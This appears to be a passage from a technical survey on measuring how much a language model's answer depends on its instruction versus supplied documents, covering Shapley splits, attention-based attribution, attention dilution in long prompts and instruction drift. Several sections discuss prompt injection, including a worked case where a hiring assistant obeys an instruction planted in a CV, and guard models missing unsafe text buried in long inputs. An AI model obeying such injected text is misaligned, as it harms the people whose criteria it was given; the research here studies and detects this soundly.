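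The account describes how a prompt should work, but ordinary models follow it only loosely. Zverev and colleagues measured this with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, adding an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Their rotated embeddings raised Mistral 7B's score by 44.1 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, so the ordinary version can't have scored above 56%. In a model like the ordinary version, the data also partly determines which function runs.

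### A two-by-two test

An experiment can check whether the two contributions add up. It needs four versions of the bridge prompt, all containing the question. Suppose the probabilities of "vert" are:

| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| With the instruction | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Together, the two texts raise the log-probability of "vert" by ln(0.9 / 0.0001), or 9.1 nats. Removing only the instruction lowers it by ln(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8 nats, and removing only the document lowers it by ln(0.9 / 0.02) = 3.8 nats. These two decreases add up to 10.6 nats, 1.5 more than the increase from both texts together.

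Starting from the bare question gives the opposite error. The instruction alone adds ln(0.02 / 0.0001) = 5.3 nats and the document alone adds 2.3, which makes 7.6, or 1.5 too few. The missing 1.5 nats are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both texts are present:

$$\ln\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.02\times0.001}=\ln4.5\approx1.5$$

Any percentage split has to assign these 1.5 nats to the instruction, the document, or both. The instruction's share of the gain is 58% if they all go to the document and 75% if they all go to the instruction.

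Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give a single split by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join the prompt. The instruction adds 5.3 nats if it joins first and 6.8 if it joins second, for an average of 6.05. The document adds 2.3 if it joins first and 3.8 if it joins second, for an average of 3.05. Shapley values always sum to the total, here 9.1 nats, so the instruction's share is 66% and the document's is 34%.

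Averaging assigns each text half of the interaction, or 0.75 nats. This convention is even-handed, but the four probabilities give no reason to prefer it to another. A reader who sees only "66%" can't tell whether the interaction was negligible or made up most of the gain, so the four probabilities are more informative than the split.

The interaction can also be negative, when the two texts supply some of the same information. Suppose the document were in French ("Le pont d'Arlen est peint en vert"), and "vert" had a probability of 0.6 with the document alone and 0.95 with both texts. Removing the instruction would now lower the log-probability of "vert" by only 0.5 nats, and removing the document would lower it by 3.9. These two drops add up to less than half of the total gain of 9.2 nats, because each text partly makes up for the loss of the other.

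### The scale and the comparison token

So far the unit has been log-probability. The same four probabilities give different splits on other scales, including log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Scale | Total gain | Interaction as part of the gain | Instruction and document (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 98% | 51% and 49% |
| Log-probability | 9.1 | 17% | 66% and 34% |
| Log-odds | 11.4 | 33% | 63% and 37% |

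The next token's probability barely changes until both the instructions and the document are present, which fits the function-and-input account. But most of the gain in its log-probability is the sum of the gains from each text alone.

The split also depends on which alternative to "vert" the analyst has in mind. Here are invented probabilities for two competitors, "Green" and "rouge" (French for red), alongside those for "vert":

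| Prompt | "vert" | "Green" | "rouge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Instruction only | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Document only | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.000001 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Given both the instruction and the document, "vert" is 100 times as likely as "Green". Removing the document leaves that ratio at 100, while removing the instruction lowers it to 0.00125, a drop of 11.3 nats in the log ratio. The instruction therefore accounts for the whole lead over "Green". The document accounts for the whole lead over "rouge", because that ratio is 1,000 with or without the instruction but falls to 1 without the document, a drop of 6.9 nats. The instruction explains why the answer is in French and the document explains why it is green, but a single split of "vert" mixes these two effects.

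These ratios contain no interaction. The numbers fit a model in which the instruction raises the scores of French words, the document raises the scores of words for green, and "vert" scores highest because it belongs to both groups. The two effects on the scores add exactly, and the 1.5 nats of interaction come entirely from the softmax, which rescales the scores in each prompt so that the probabilities sum to 1. So the function-and-input account doesn't rule out a clean split if the analyst picks the right comparison.

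For other instructions, no comparison separates the two shares. Suppose the instruction were "Reply with the number of letters in the colour" and the answer "5". The instruction alone favours digits in general, and the document alone gives no reason to prefer "5" to "3", which would be the answer if the bridge were red. If "5" leads "3" by 6 nats when the model has both texts, and has no lead when it has only one or neither, then taking away either text removes the full 6 nats. Shapley values would assign each text 3 nats, or 50%, but only by convention.

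### Removing parts of the documents

Most published methods avoid this problem by keeping the instruction and question fixed and dividing the credit among pieces of the supplied material. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, cut the material into sentences, removed random sets of them and recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original response. They then fitted a linear model to the log-odds of that response:

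$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because usually only a few sentences matter, and it reduces the number of runs needed.

One of their examples amounts to a two-by-two test on a real model. Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and the fit used 32 random removals. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, so the measured log-odds formed four clusters, depending on which of the two remained. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about as much as the two separate removals combined. Additivity therefore held well, but between two pieces of input to the same function, which is an easier case than an instruction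 and a document.

A linear fit has one advantage over a bare Shapley split, which is that its errors expose the interaction. For the four bridge prompts, an ordinary least-squares fit to the log-odds gives exactly the Shapley values, 7.2 for the instruction and 4.2 for the document. But it misses each of the four measurements by 0.95, a warning that the two numbers leave something out. (With more than two parts, such a fit and Shapley values generally differ.)

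Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and two kinds of question answering. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every simpler method at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the response's probability. Attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well in Llama-3-8B but poorly in Phi-3-mini, so its success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another.

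ContextCite also ranked a planted prompt injection as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This helps detect attacks, but a split by origin would count the injection's influence in the document share, even though the injection is an instruction.

Randl and colleagues instead used Shapley values to score each whole document's contribution to each token of the answer. They first let the model answer with all the documents present. Then, for each subset of documents, they measured the model's output for every token of that original answer, supplying the original tokens before it. Otherwise, a prompt with fewer documents might lead to a differently worded answer, leaving no common token to compare.

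Calculating exact Shapley values for ten documents requires all 1,024 subsets. Randl and colleagues used 100 subsets and averaged many estimates made from samples of those 100, pairing each subset with its complement. In a test with five documents, where exact values were available, this method came closer to the exact values than the standard approximation did.

Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters used documents in a nearly all-or-nothing way. A few documents scored high, and the rest scored near a common low level. The retriever, the search program that supplies the documents, had often ranked the high-scoring ones low. Its top-ranked document was not among the answering model's three highest-scoring documents for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and dataset.

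The retriever scores how well a query and a document match, so the two texts can't act separately. Randl and colleagues explain that score for the query and for the document in separate calculations, to avoid cross-effects between them. They used integrated gradients, which start from a baseline input, so they had to choose how to represent a missing word. That choice also affects the faithfulness scores. Replacing words with the token for unknown text gave scores of 0.50 and 0.73 for two retrievers, while the padding token, which the original method's paper suggests, gave 0.41 and 0.67.

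Instructions raise the same issue. Deleting "Reply in French with one word" removes both the request for French and the length limit. If the model then starts with "The" instead of "Green", the loss on "vert" partly reflects the missing limit. Replacing the sentence with "Reply with one word" would isolate the effect of asking for French.

### Learning which attention heads predict the effect of removal

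Repeating at least 32 runs for every answer is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict the effects of removal from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores a source $s$, such as a word or sentence, as

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient. A plain average gives every head the same coefficient.

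The coefficients can change how two sources compare. Suppose one head puts 0.06 of its attention on the first source and 0.24 on the second, and another head puts 0.30 and 0.10. The plain averages are 0.18 and 0.17. With coefficients of 1 and 4 for the two heads, the scores are 1.26 and 0.64, so the first source scores about twice as high as the second.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 training examples. For each example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked attention to a random half of the sources 32 times and recorded the response's probability each time. They chose the coefficients whose scores best correlated with those probabilities. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

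AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each response, and it beat both averaged attention and gradients. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instruction-following examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The attention weights thus contained much of the relevant information, but averaging them across heads obscured it.

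AT2's coefficients were learned for supplied text and, in a separate test, for a model's written reasoning. An attention head that helps the model follow a request to answer in French may do little to retrieve facts, and so may receive a coefficient near zero. Before using AT2 to compare an instruction with a document, an analyst would have to retrain it with instructions among the blocked sources. Even then, it would not account for interaction between the instruction and the document, because it predicts the effect of blocking several sources by adding their scores.

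### Changing the embeddings slightly

Instead of removing a token, one can change its embedding by a tiny amount and see how the output responds. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the Jacobian $J_t$, a matrix of the rates at which the final state at the last position changes with each number in the embedding of token $t$. They choose a direction $v$ in that final state and define the token's influence as

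$$\text{Influence}_t=\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2$$

Each input token's score is the largest change along the direction $v$ that a small, fixed-size change to its embedding could cause. The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope uses the output vector of one target token, such as "vert", so it explains the score the model gives that token. Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the whole next-token distribution, and Temperature Scope uses the direction that makes the model more or less confident.

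In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B had to complete a description of a person's politics. With the same prompt, the target token "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", while the target token "conservative" depended most on "the South". In another prompt, written like a system message, the score of "truthful" depended most on "deceive", and the score of "nice" depended most on "argue".

Liu and colleagues allow any direction for $v$, so one could also use their method to answer the two bridge questions separately. Subtracting the output vector of "Green" from that of "vert" gives a direction for the choice of language, and subtracting the output vector of "rouge" from that of "vert" gives a direction for the choice of colour. Liu and colleagues did not test these contrasts. The scores would rank tokens but would not give shares. Each score is a length, so it discards the sign, as METER's absolute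 values do, and the scores don't sum to any property of the output.

To test the rankings, Liu and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of the most influential 5% to 20% of tokens and measured the drop in the correct token's log-probability. The tasks were predicting the last word of a story passage and translating from German. Fisher and Temperature Scopes don't use the correct token, yet they generally did as well as methods that do, though the margins were often tiny. On stories with LLaMA-3.2 3B, both scored −1.17 and Semantic Scope scored −1.16, where lower is better and random removal scored −0.23. Liu and colleagues infer that tokens that matter for the whole distribution also drive particular predictions. That may hold on average, but the test didn't examine why one candidate beat another, which is where "liberal" and "conservative" differed.

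Integrated gradients did much worse on the same stories, at −0.67. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the path from an all-zero input to the real one. Near the start of the path, the input resembles no real text, and the attention sink makes the earliest tokens look important. As with rollout, this would inflate the score of an instruction at the start of the prompt. Randl and colleagues also found that an all-zero baseline did worse than the unknown-text token, so the choice of baseline may explain part of the failure.

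Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, turn sensitivity into an amount of information. Their measure, Geometric Information Flow, adds random noise to the embeddings of one span and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. It then asks how much the next token reveals about the noise, a quantity called mutual information. If "vert" is equally likely whatever the noise, the flow is zero. Exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so they use an approximation for small noise:

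$$\text{GIF}=\tfrac12\ln\det(I+\tau M)\;\le\;\tfrac{\tau}{2}\operatorname{tr}M,\qquad M=J^\top W^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)WJ$$

Here $\tau$ is the variance of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is the Jacobian for the whole span, $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. The matrix $M$ describes how far noise in each direction moves those probabilities. Štorek and colleagues gave a proof, checked in the Lean proof language, that as the noise shrinks, the true flow exceeds this value by at most terms that vanish faster than $\tau$.

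The simpler expression on the right is based on the trace of $M$. The trace for two spans together is the sum of their separate traces, so the instruction share and the document share would total 100%. They add up because the trace leaves out the parts of $M$ that describe how noise in one span reinforces or cancels noise in the other. This additivity is a property of the trace, so it would hold even for the letter-counting prompt.

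In the worked example, a hiring assistant's system prompt sets the criteria for candidates. A CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant regardless, and the assistant obeys. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the injection, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining text. Dividing by the sum would give the injection a 66% share. That share would describe how sensitive the recommendation is to small changes in each text, not what would happen without the injection.

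Like the gradient of the loss, the flow shrinks when the model is confident. With only two candidate tokens, the middle factor of $M$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so raising the probability of "vert" from 0.9 to 0.9991 cuts the flow from every span by a factor of about 100.

Štorek and colleagues tested the measure, GIF, on records of AI agents that had encountered prompt injections or handled private data. For each action, they ranked the earlier tokens and counted how many of the top ones belonged to the injected or private text. On AgentDojo, using the top five tokens, GIF separated successful attacks from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the gradient of a single token's score and 0.56 for an attention-based method. With the top 50 tokens, the figures were 0.91, 0.90 and 0.84. Most of the advantage over attention therefore came from using gradients, and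 little from considering the whole distribution. Attention did better than GIF on one of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.80 using 50 tokens.

A method can rank source tokens accurately and still give inaccurate shares. Štorek and colleagues save time by estimating the trace from random probes. On 150 tokens from agents' tool calls, even their fastest setting ranked source tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.957. But the sizes of the scores were off by 34% at that setting and 22% at the slowest, even after correction for overall scale. A share depends on those sizes, although errors on single tokens may partly cancel when scores are summed over a whole span.

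The scores may also depend less on the particular model than the formula suggests. Štorek and colleagues replaced the model under study with Qwen3 0.6B, which is up to 200 times smaller, and used it to choose the one to three text spans shown to a second model, which judged each action. The second model's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 points. A small model can evidently find the suspicious text for a large one. But if two such different models lead to the same verdicts, the verdicts can't show how much the large model drew on its instruction and how much on its documents.

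## How does prompt length change the measured balance?

Two prompts can give different instruction shares only because one contains more text. Suppose every document token has the attention score $s$ and every instruction token has the score $s+b$. The factor $e^s$ cancels in the softmax, so with $n_I$ instruction tokens and $n_D$ document tokens the instruction share is

$$R=\frac{n_I e^{s+b}}{n_I e^{s+b}+n_D e^{s}}=\frac{n_I e^{b}}{n_I e^{b}+n_D}$$

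If $b$ is 3, each instruction token gets about 20 times the weight of a document token. Here is what happens to a 20-token instruction as the document grows:

| Document tokens | Weight of one instruction token relative to one document token | Instruction share | Mass on the instruction if there is a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

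The share falls from two thirds to a fiftieth, although the head's preference for instruction tokens stays the same. This is called dilution. The last column adds an attention sink that gets 2,000 times the weight of a document token. From 200 to 2,000 document tokens, the share falls by a factor of four, but the attention mass on the instruction falls by less than half, because most of the attention that the longer document gains comes from the sink. The share can therefore overstate the drop in how much the head copies from the instruction.

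To keep the share constant, $b$ would have to grow by ln 10, or about 2.3, each time the document became ten times as long. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a single token that holds the answer. To guarantee that token half of the weight among $T$ tokens, its score must exceed every other score by ln(T − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 11.5 at 100,000. The paper also reports that Qwen3 models became much worse at finding a bug in code and an error in a bank log as the code or log got longer. However, the added text was more code and more transactions, so the number of plausible wrong answers also grew.

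The softmax formula implies that an instruction's share of attention tends to zero as the context grows, but whether the model also becomes less likely to follow the instruction has to be tested. *StateGate* (2026), a method for controlling AI agents, assumes in its theory that the chance of an agent acting on a statement tends to zero as the context grows.

### Instruction drift in long conversations

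Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made an early attempt to connect prompt length to this balance. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced the latest user message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program, in this case a language detector. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined less, but its score still fell by 10%.

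Li and colleagues then tracked the attention mass on the system prompt in the smaller LLaMA2-7B, and plotted it for one head over 12 conversations. The mass stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. If the head spread its attention evenly, 100 tokens from the user and 100 tokens from the model would lower the mass equally, so the number of tokens can't fully explain the drops. They suggest that the vectors for the model's own text stay close in direction to those for the system prompt, while a user's text introduces new directions. They prove this for a simplified transformer without feedforward layers. The proof concerns the vectors rather than the attention weights, so it makes the attention pattern plausible but does not derive it.

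Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also measured drift and attention in different models, so the data can't show whether the conversations that lost the most attention drifted the most.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises attention to the system prompt while the model runs. If $\pi$ is the attention mass on the system prompt and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are

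$$a'_{nj}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,a_{nj} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,a_{nj} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method changes the mass on the system prompt from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$. With $k=0.5$, a mass of 0.25 doubles to 0.50, while a mass of 0.01 grows tenfold to 0.10, so the increase is proportionally larger when the original mass is smaller. This slows dilution but doesn't stop it, since a tenfold fall in the original mass still produces a 3.2-fold fall in the adjusted mass.

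In LLaMA2-70B-chat, split-softmax made the model follow its system prompt more reliably but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation had both effects too, as did classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax made the model follow the prompt at least as reliably as either of these methods did. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later.

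Later work supports a causal role for attention, within limits. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) used split-softmax in selected heads to change the attention on the one relevant document among 20. Moderate boosts raised accuracy above its baseline of 0.59, but a strong boost in 600 heads lowered it below the baseline. Reducing attention to the relevant document lowered accuracy to as little as 0.32, close to the 0.28 that the model scored without that document.

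Drift also persists in newer models. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations and found that accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even when the user set a single constraint at the start. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its tasks and that reminders reduced it. Dilution would keep lowering the share, though more and more slowly, so a stable level of drift suggests that behavior does not track the share closely.

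A model that stops following an instruction can often still recite it. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases but was much less reliable at following them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) uses the rate of such "knows-but-violates" cases as its main measure. These results show that the instruction remains accessible, but they don't rule out a lack of attention, because a request to recite an instruction directs the model's attention to it in a way that an ordinary turn does not.

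*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that compliance falls sharply as requirements accumulate, but that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. In the dilution formula, with 20,000 document tokens, a second copy of the 20-token instruction would raise the instruction's share only from 0.02 to 0.04. The recovery therefore probably comes more from the second copy's position than from the extra tokens.

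The preference $b$ can also change with training. *HIPO* (2026) trained a model to comply with its system prompt, and attention moved from the user's message to the system prompt without any direct change to the attention weights. *DIAL* (2026) reports that training on long contexts reduces drift.

### How fast a prompt fades from the model's internal state

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) asks how much of a prompt remains in the network after a long stretch of later text. The title refers to the physics result that a black hole retains only a few properties of whatever formed it.

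The theorem has two conditions. Attention scores must stay between some limits $-B$ and $B$, and the vectors that enter the normalisation steps must not shrink towards zero, because rescaling a tiny vector would magnify tiny differences. The first condition means that no token can get more than $e^{2B}$ times the weight of another. For a prompt of $P$ tokens, the attention mass that it receives from a position $i$ tokens after its end is therefore limited:

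$$A(\text{prompt})\le\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+i}$$

By the dilution lemma, if two prompts precede the same $t$ tokens of text, the effect of the choice of prompt on the next token approaches zero as $t$ grows. Relay tokens can slow this loss, but Xiang proves that in a network with $L$ layers they add only logarithmic factors. The final internal states for the two prompts differ by at most a constant times $P(L+\ln t)^{L-1}/t$.

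The text may have to be very long before this limit excludes anything. The lemma also holds with the actual gap between the highest and lowest scores in place of $2B$. In the early layers of a trained model, Pythia-160m, that gap was typically 17 or more. With a gap that large and a 28-token prompt, the limit would stay above 1, and so exclude nothing, for more than 600 million tokens. Xiang says that the bound is uninformative for trained models at the lengths in the experiments.

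In those experiments, Xiang measured the fading directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and comparing the internal states along that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank with text length $t$ roughly as $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$, so ten times as much text reduced it by a factor of 3.5 to 5. It shrank more slowly in untrained copies. The difference shrank at about the same rate for two unrelated sentences as for two sentences that differed in one word.

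Attention to the prompt was a poor guide to the rate of forgetting. In an untrained Pythia-160m, 73% to 97% of the remaining difference in every layer after the first was carried by relays, which attention to the prompt does not measure. In the fully trained model, much of the attention weight went to attention sinks inside the prompt, which held nothing specific to that prompt. Attention predicted this rate only for a short period early in training, and weighting it by the value vectors did not help. Xiang therefore calls attention weights a misleading proxy.

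However, changing attention did change the forgetting. Xiang added a bias to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the distance. This bias would exactly cancel dilution in a head that spread its attention evenly. The table shows the decay exponent in the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, where a smaller number means slower forgetting. The control boosted a stretch as long as the prompt at the start of the later text.

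| Strength of boost | Prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Later text boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Half | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The control makes it unlikely that the boost worked just by disturbing the network. The control's own modest effect makes sense because the first tokens after the prompt have already absorbed some of the prompt's content. In another version, Xiang tuned the bias for each head to stop its attention to the prompt from falling. In the trained model, the difference between the two prompts then grew with distance instead of staying level, as it should have. This is another sign that attention and information don't change together.

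Xiang also tested the system prompt "answer only in French" on chat models that wrote 2,048 tokens. With a half-strength boost, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the 1.5B model it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost of the same average size worked as well. But boosting also raised the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that drifted into talking about the instruction itself, from 19% to at least 56%. The boost also seemed to help in eight-turn conversations, but 32 conversations per condition were too few to be sure.

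A prompt can also influence the next token through text the model has already generated. Xiang trained simple classifiers to predict the prompt from a short window of freely generated text, 512 tokens into the output. The classifiers still identified the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, but could no longer detect a changed word or a paraphrase. French text makes further French likely, so an instruction that the last position barely attends to may still be the reason a long answer is in French. An attention share measured late in the answer would miss that influence.

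### Length and competing content

Longer prompts usually contain more material that resembles the answer. The dilution formula doesn't capture how much this matters because it gives all document tokens the same score. Suppose a fact's score is 12 points above that of ordinary filler. Among 30,000 filler tokens, the fact still gets 84% of the weight, but adding one competing token with the same score as the fact lowers its share to 46%.

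*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of prompt length from the effect of competing statements. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for that code. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other statements of the same form, keeping the total length and the position of the evidence fixed. The five models tested had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

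Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was still at least 0.96 at 32,000 tokens, though one model, OLMo-2-1B, lost some accuracy at 2,048 tokens. When the prompt contained competing statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Statements that gave the same key a different value, such as a second code for the river, did far more damage than statements about other keys. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats without such a conflict and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one.

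Part of this loss was unavoidable. The rival statements have the same form as the evidence, so the prompt gives no basis for choosing the correct code. A model that divided its probability evenly would lose ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with one rival and 1.95 nats with six. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than that, 1.37 nats with one rival and 3.45 with six or more, but "failure" is a harsh word for being unable to settle a contradiction. In the bridge prompt, a second sentence saying that the bridge is red would create the same problem in a document of two sentences.

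Liu also measured attention and loss in the same trials, which Li and colleagues had not done. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt, and averaged their attention mass on the evidence from the last position to get $a^*$. Over 126,473 trials, $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until $a^*$ fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A small fall in attention that crosses this level may therefore raise the loss more than a large fall that stays above it.

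These percentages depend partly on the mix of trials. Prompt length in the main analysis ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, while the competing content ranged from none to severe, which limited how much of the variance length could explain. In prompts without a conflict, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, so much of its predictive power came from distinguishing prompts with a conflict from those without one. Liu did not change the attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

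The study also casts doubt on masking, a common control for length. Du and colleagues had hidden the filler from attention but still counted it in the position numbers, and they concluded from the remaining errors that length alone lowers accuracy. When Liu did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could read it. Masking creates large gaps between positions, which don't occur in training, so it introduces a problem of its own. Visible padding can also lower accuracy. On MMLU questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space, but only to 57.5% with neutral text.

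### Unsafe text in a long document

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a similar test on guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, they placed unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe inputs caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe inputs correctly labelled safe fell by only 1.3 points.

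For six of the guards, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the last position's attention, averaged over all heads and layers, went to the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else, including the start token and the chat template. Attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and attention to the filler rose. The models' scores also favored "unsafe" over "safe" by a smaller margin.

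The dilution formula allows a fivefold fall when the text grows 128-fold, if the passage starts with nearly all of the attention on the two spans. For a 100-token passage with $b=4.4$, the share would also fall fivefold, from 0.98 in 256 tokens to 0.20 in 32,768.

To control for length, Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 for harmless filler. They conclude that dilution causes most of the failure. But the guard could detect the problem in any of hundreds of copies, so this test may understate the harm from length.

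Across models and lengths, attention to the unsafe passage had a correlation of 0.56 with detection after controlling for length. The correlation comes from 48 averages, eight lengths for each of six guard models, so differences between the models may contribute to it. Chen and colleagues present it as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of cause.

Their interventions on inputs of 8,000 words or more are stronger evidence. When the guards could see only the unsafe passage and the template, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they saw an equal amount of filler instead, they answered "unsafe" in only 24.0% of cases, so shortening the input was not enough to raise detection. Some of the detections in the full text were probably false alarms, since the guards sometimes answered "unsafe" with only filler to read.

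Chen and colleagues also multiplied the last position's attention to the unsafe passage in the 5% of heads that picked it out most consistently. Multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in random heads did not help. The 6.4-point gain is less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. The rest may depend on other heads, or on information that reaches the last position through earlier ones.

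Splitting long inputs into chunks and flagging the whole input if any chunk looked unsafe worked better than sharpening attention in these heads. On Chen and colleagues' own test, chunking raised F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised the rate of false alarms on safe inputs from 16.9% to 29.4%.

Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage led to slightly better detection than random filler, by 2 to 4 points, so similar content was not always harmful. This fits Liu's results, where statements that merely resembled the evidence did little damage. Content hurts when it supports a different answer.

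### Comparing prompts of different lengths

Raw instruction shares are comparable between prompts whose spans have the same lengths. For other prompts, one can solve the dilution formula for the preference per token:

$$\hat b=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}+\ln\frac{n_D}{n_I}$$

The preference $\hat b$ is the logarithm of the ratio between per-token attention to the instruction and per-token attention to the document. Suppose a 20-token instruction has an attention share of 0.67 beside 200 document tokens and 0.30 beside 2,000. Then $\hat b$ is 3.0 in the first prompt and 3.8 in the second, so the head favors instruction tokens more strongly in the longer prompt, even though the instruction's share is lower. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a similar log ratio to compare attention to the user's evidence with attention to the model's own earlier claims. Chen and colleagues use the ratio without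 the logarithm to find heads that pick out unsafe text.

The correction can mislead in the opposite direction. If a prompt has 200 document tokens and $b=3$, adding 1,800 tokens of filler that score 5 points below the original document barely changes the instruction share, from 0.67 to 0.65, but raises $\hat b$ from 3.0 to 5.2. The head scores the original tokens exactly as before, and $\hat b$ rises only because the average document token is less relevant. The share, $\hat b$ and the attention mass are therefore worth reporting together. Rollout scores need a separate check because they can rise with length.

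These numbers can separate the effect of length from that of content only if the experiment varies the two separately. For the bridge prompt, an experiment could compare several 2,000-token documents that all contain the sentence about Arlen in the same place. One would add neutral prose, another would list the colours of other bridges, and a third would claim that the bridge at Arlen is red. A fourth could add "Reply in German", which competes with the instruction instead of the fact. The filler should stay visible, and the instruction should stay equally far from the answer. Comparing the neutral version with a short prompt would then show the effect of length, and comparing the long versions with one another would show the effect of content.

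The experiment should also record the answer in every trial, as Liu's did. If the instruction share falls but "vert" remains as likely as before, only attention has changed. If both fall, boosting attention to the instruction can test whether the first fall caused the second, with an equal boost to another span as a control. It is still unknown how low the instruction share can go before a model stops following the instruction, because Liu's trials concerned a fact in a document, and Li and colleagues did not measure attention and obedience together in the same conversation.

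## Does attention to an instruction show that the model follows it?

To test this, an experimenter has to measure attention and obedience in the same response, and the response must show which text the model obeyed. Ordinary prompts often leave this unclear. A model might answer the bridge question in French because of the instruction or because the document is in French. Prompt injection removes much of the doubt by adding a second instruction that conflicts with the first. If "Reply in German" is added to the bridge document, "vert" shows that the model followed the original instruction, "grün" that it followed the document, and "green" that it followed neither.

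The early work on attention recorded only whether a prompt contained an injection. That is enough for building an injection detector, but models often ignore injected instructions, so testing whether attention shows that a model follows them also requires recording what the model did.

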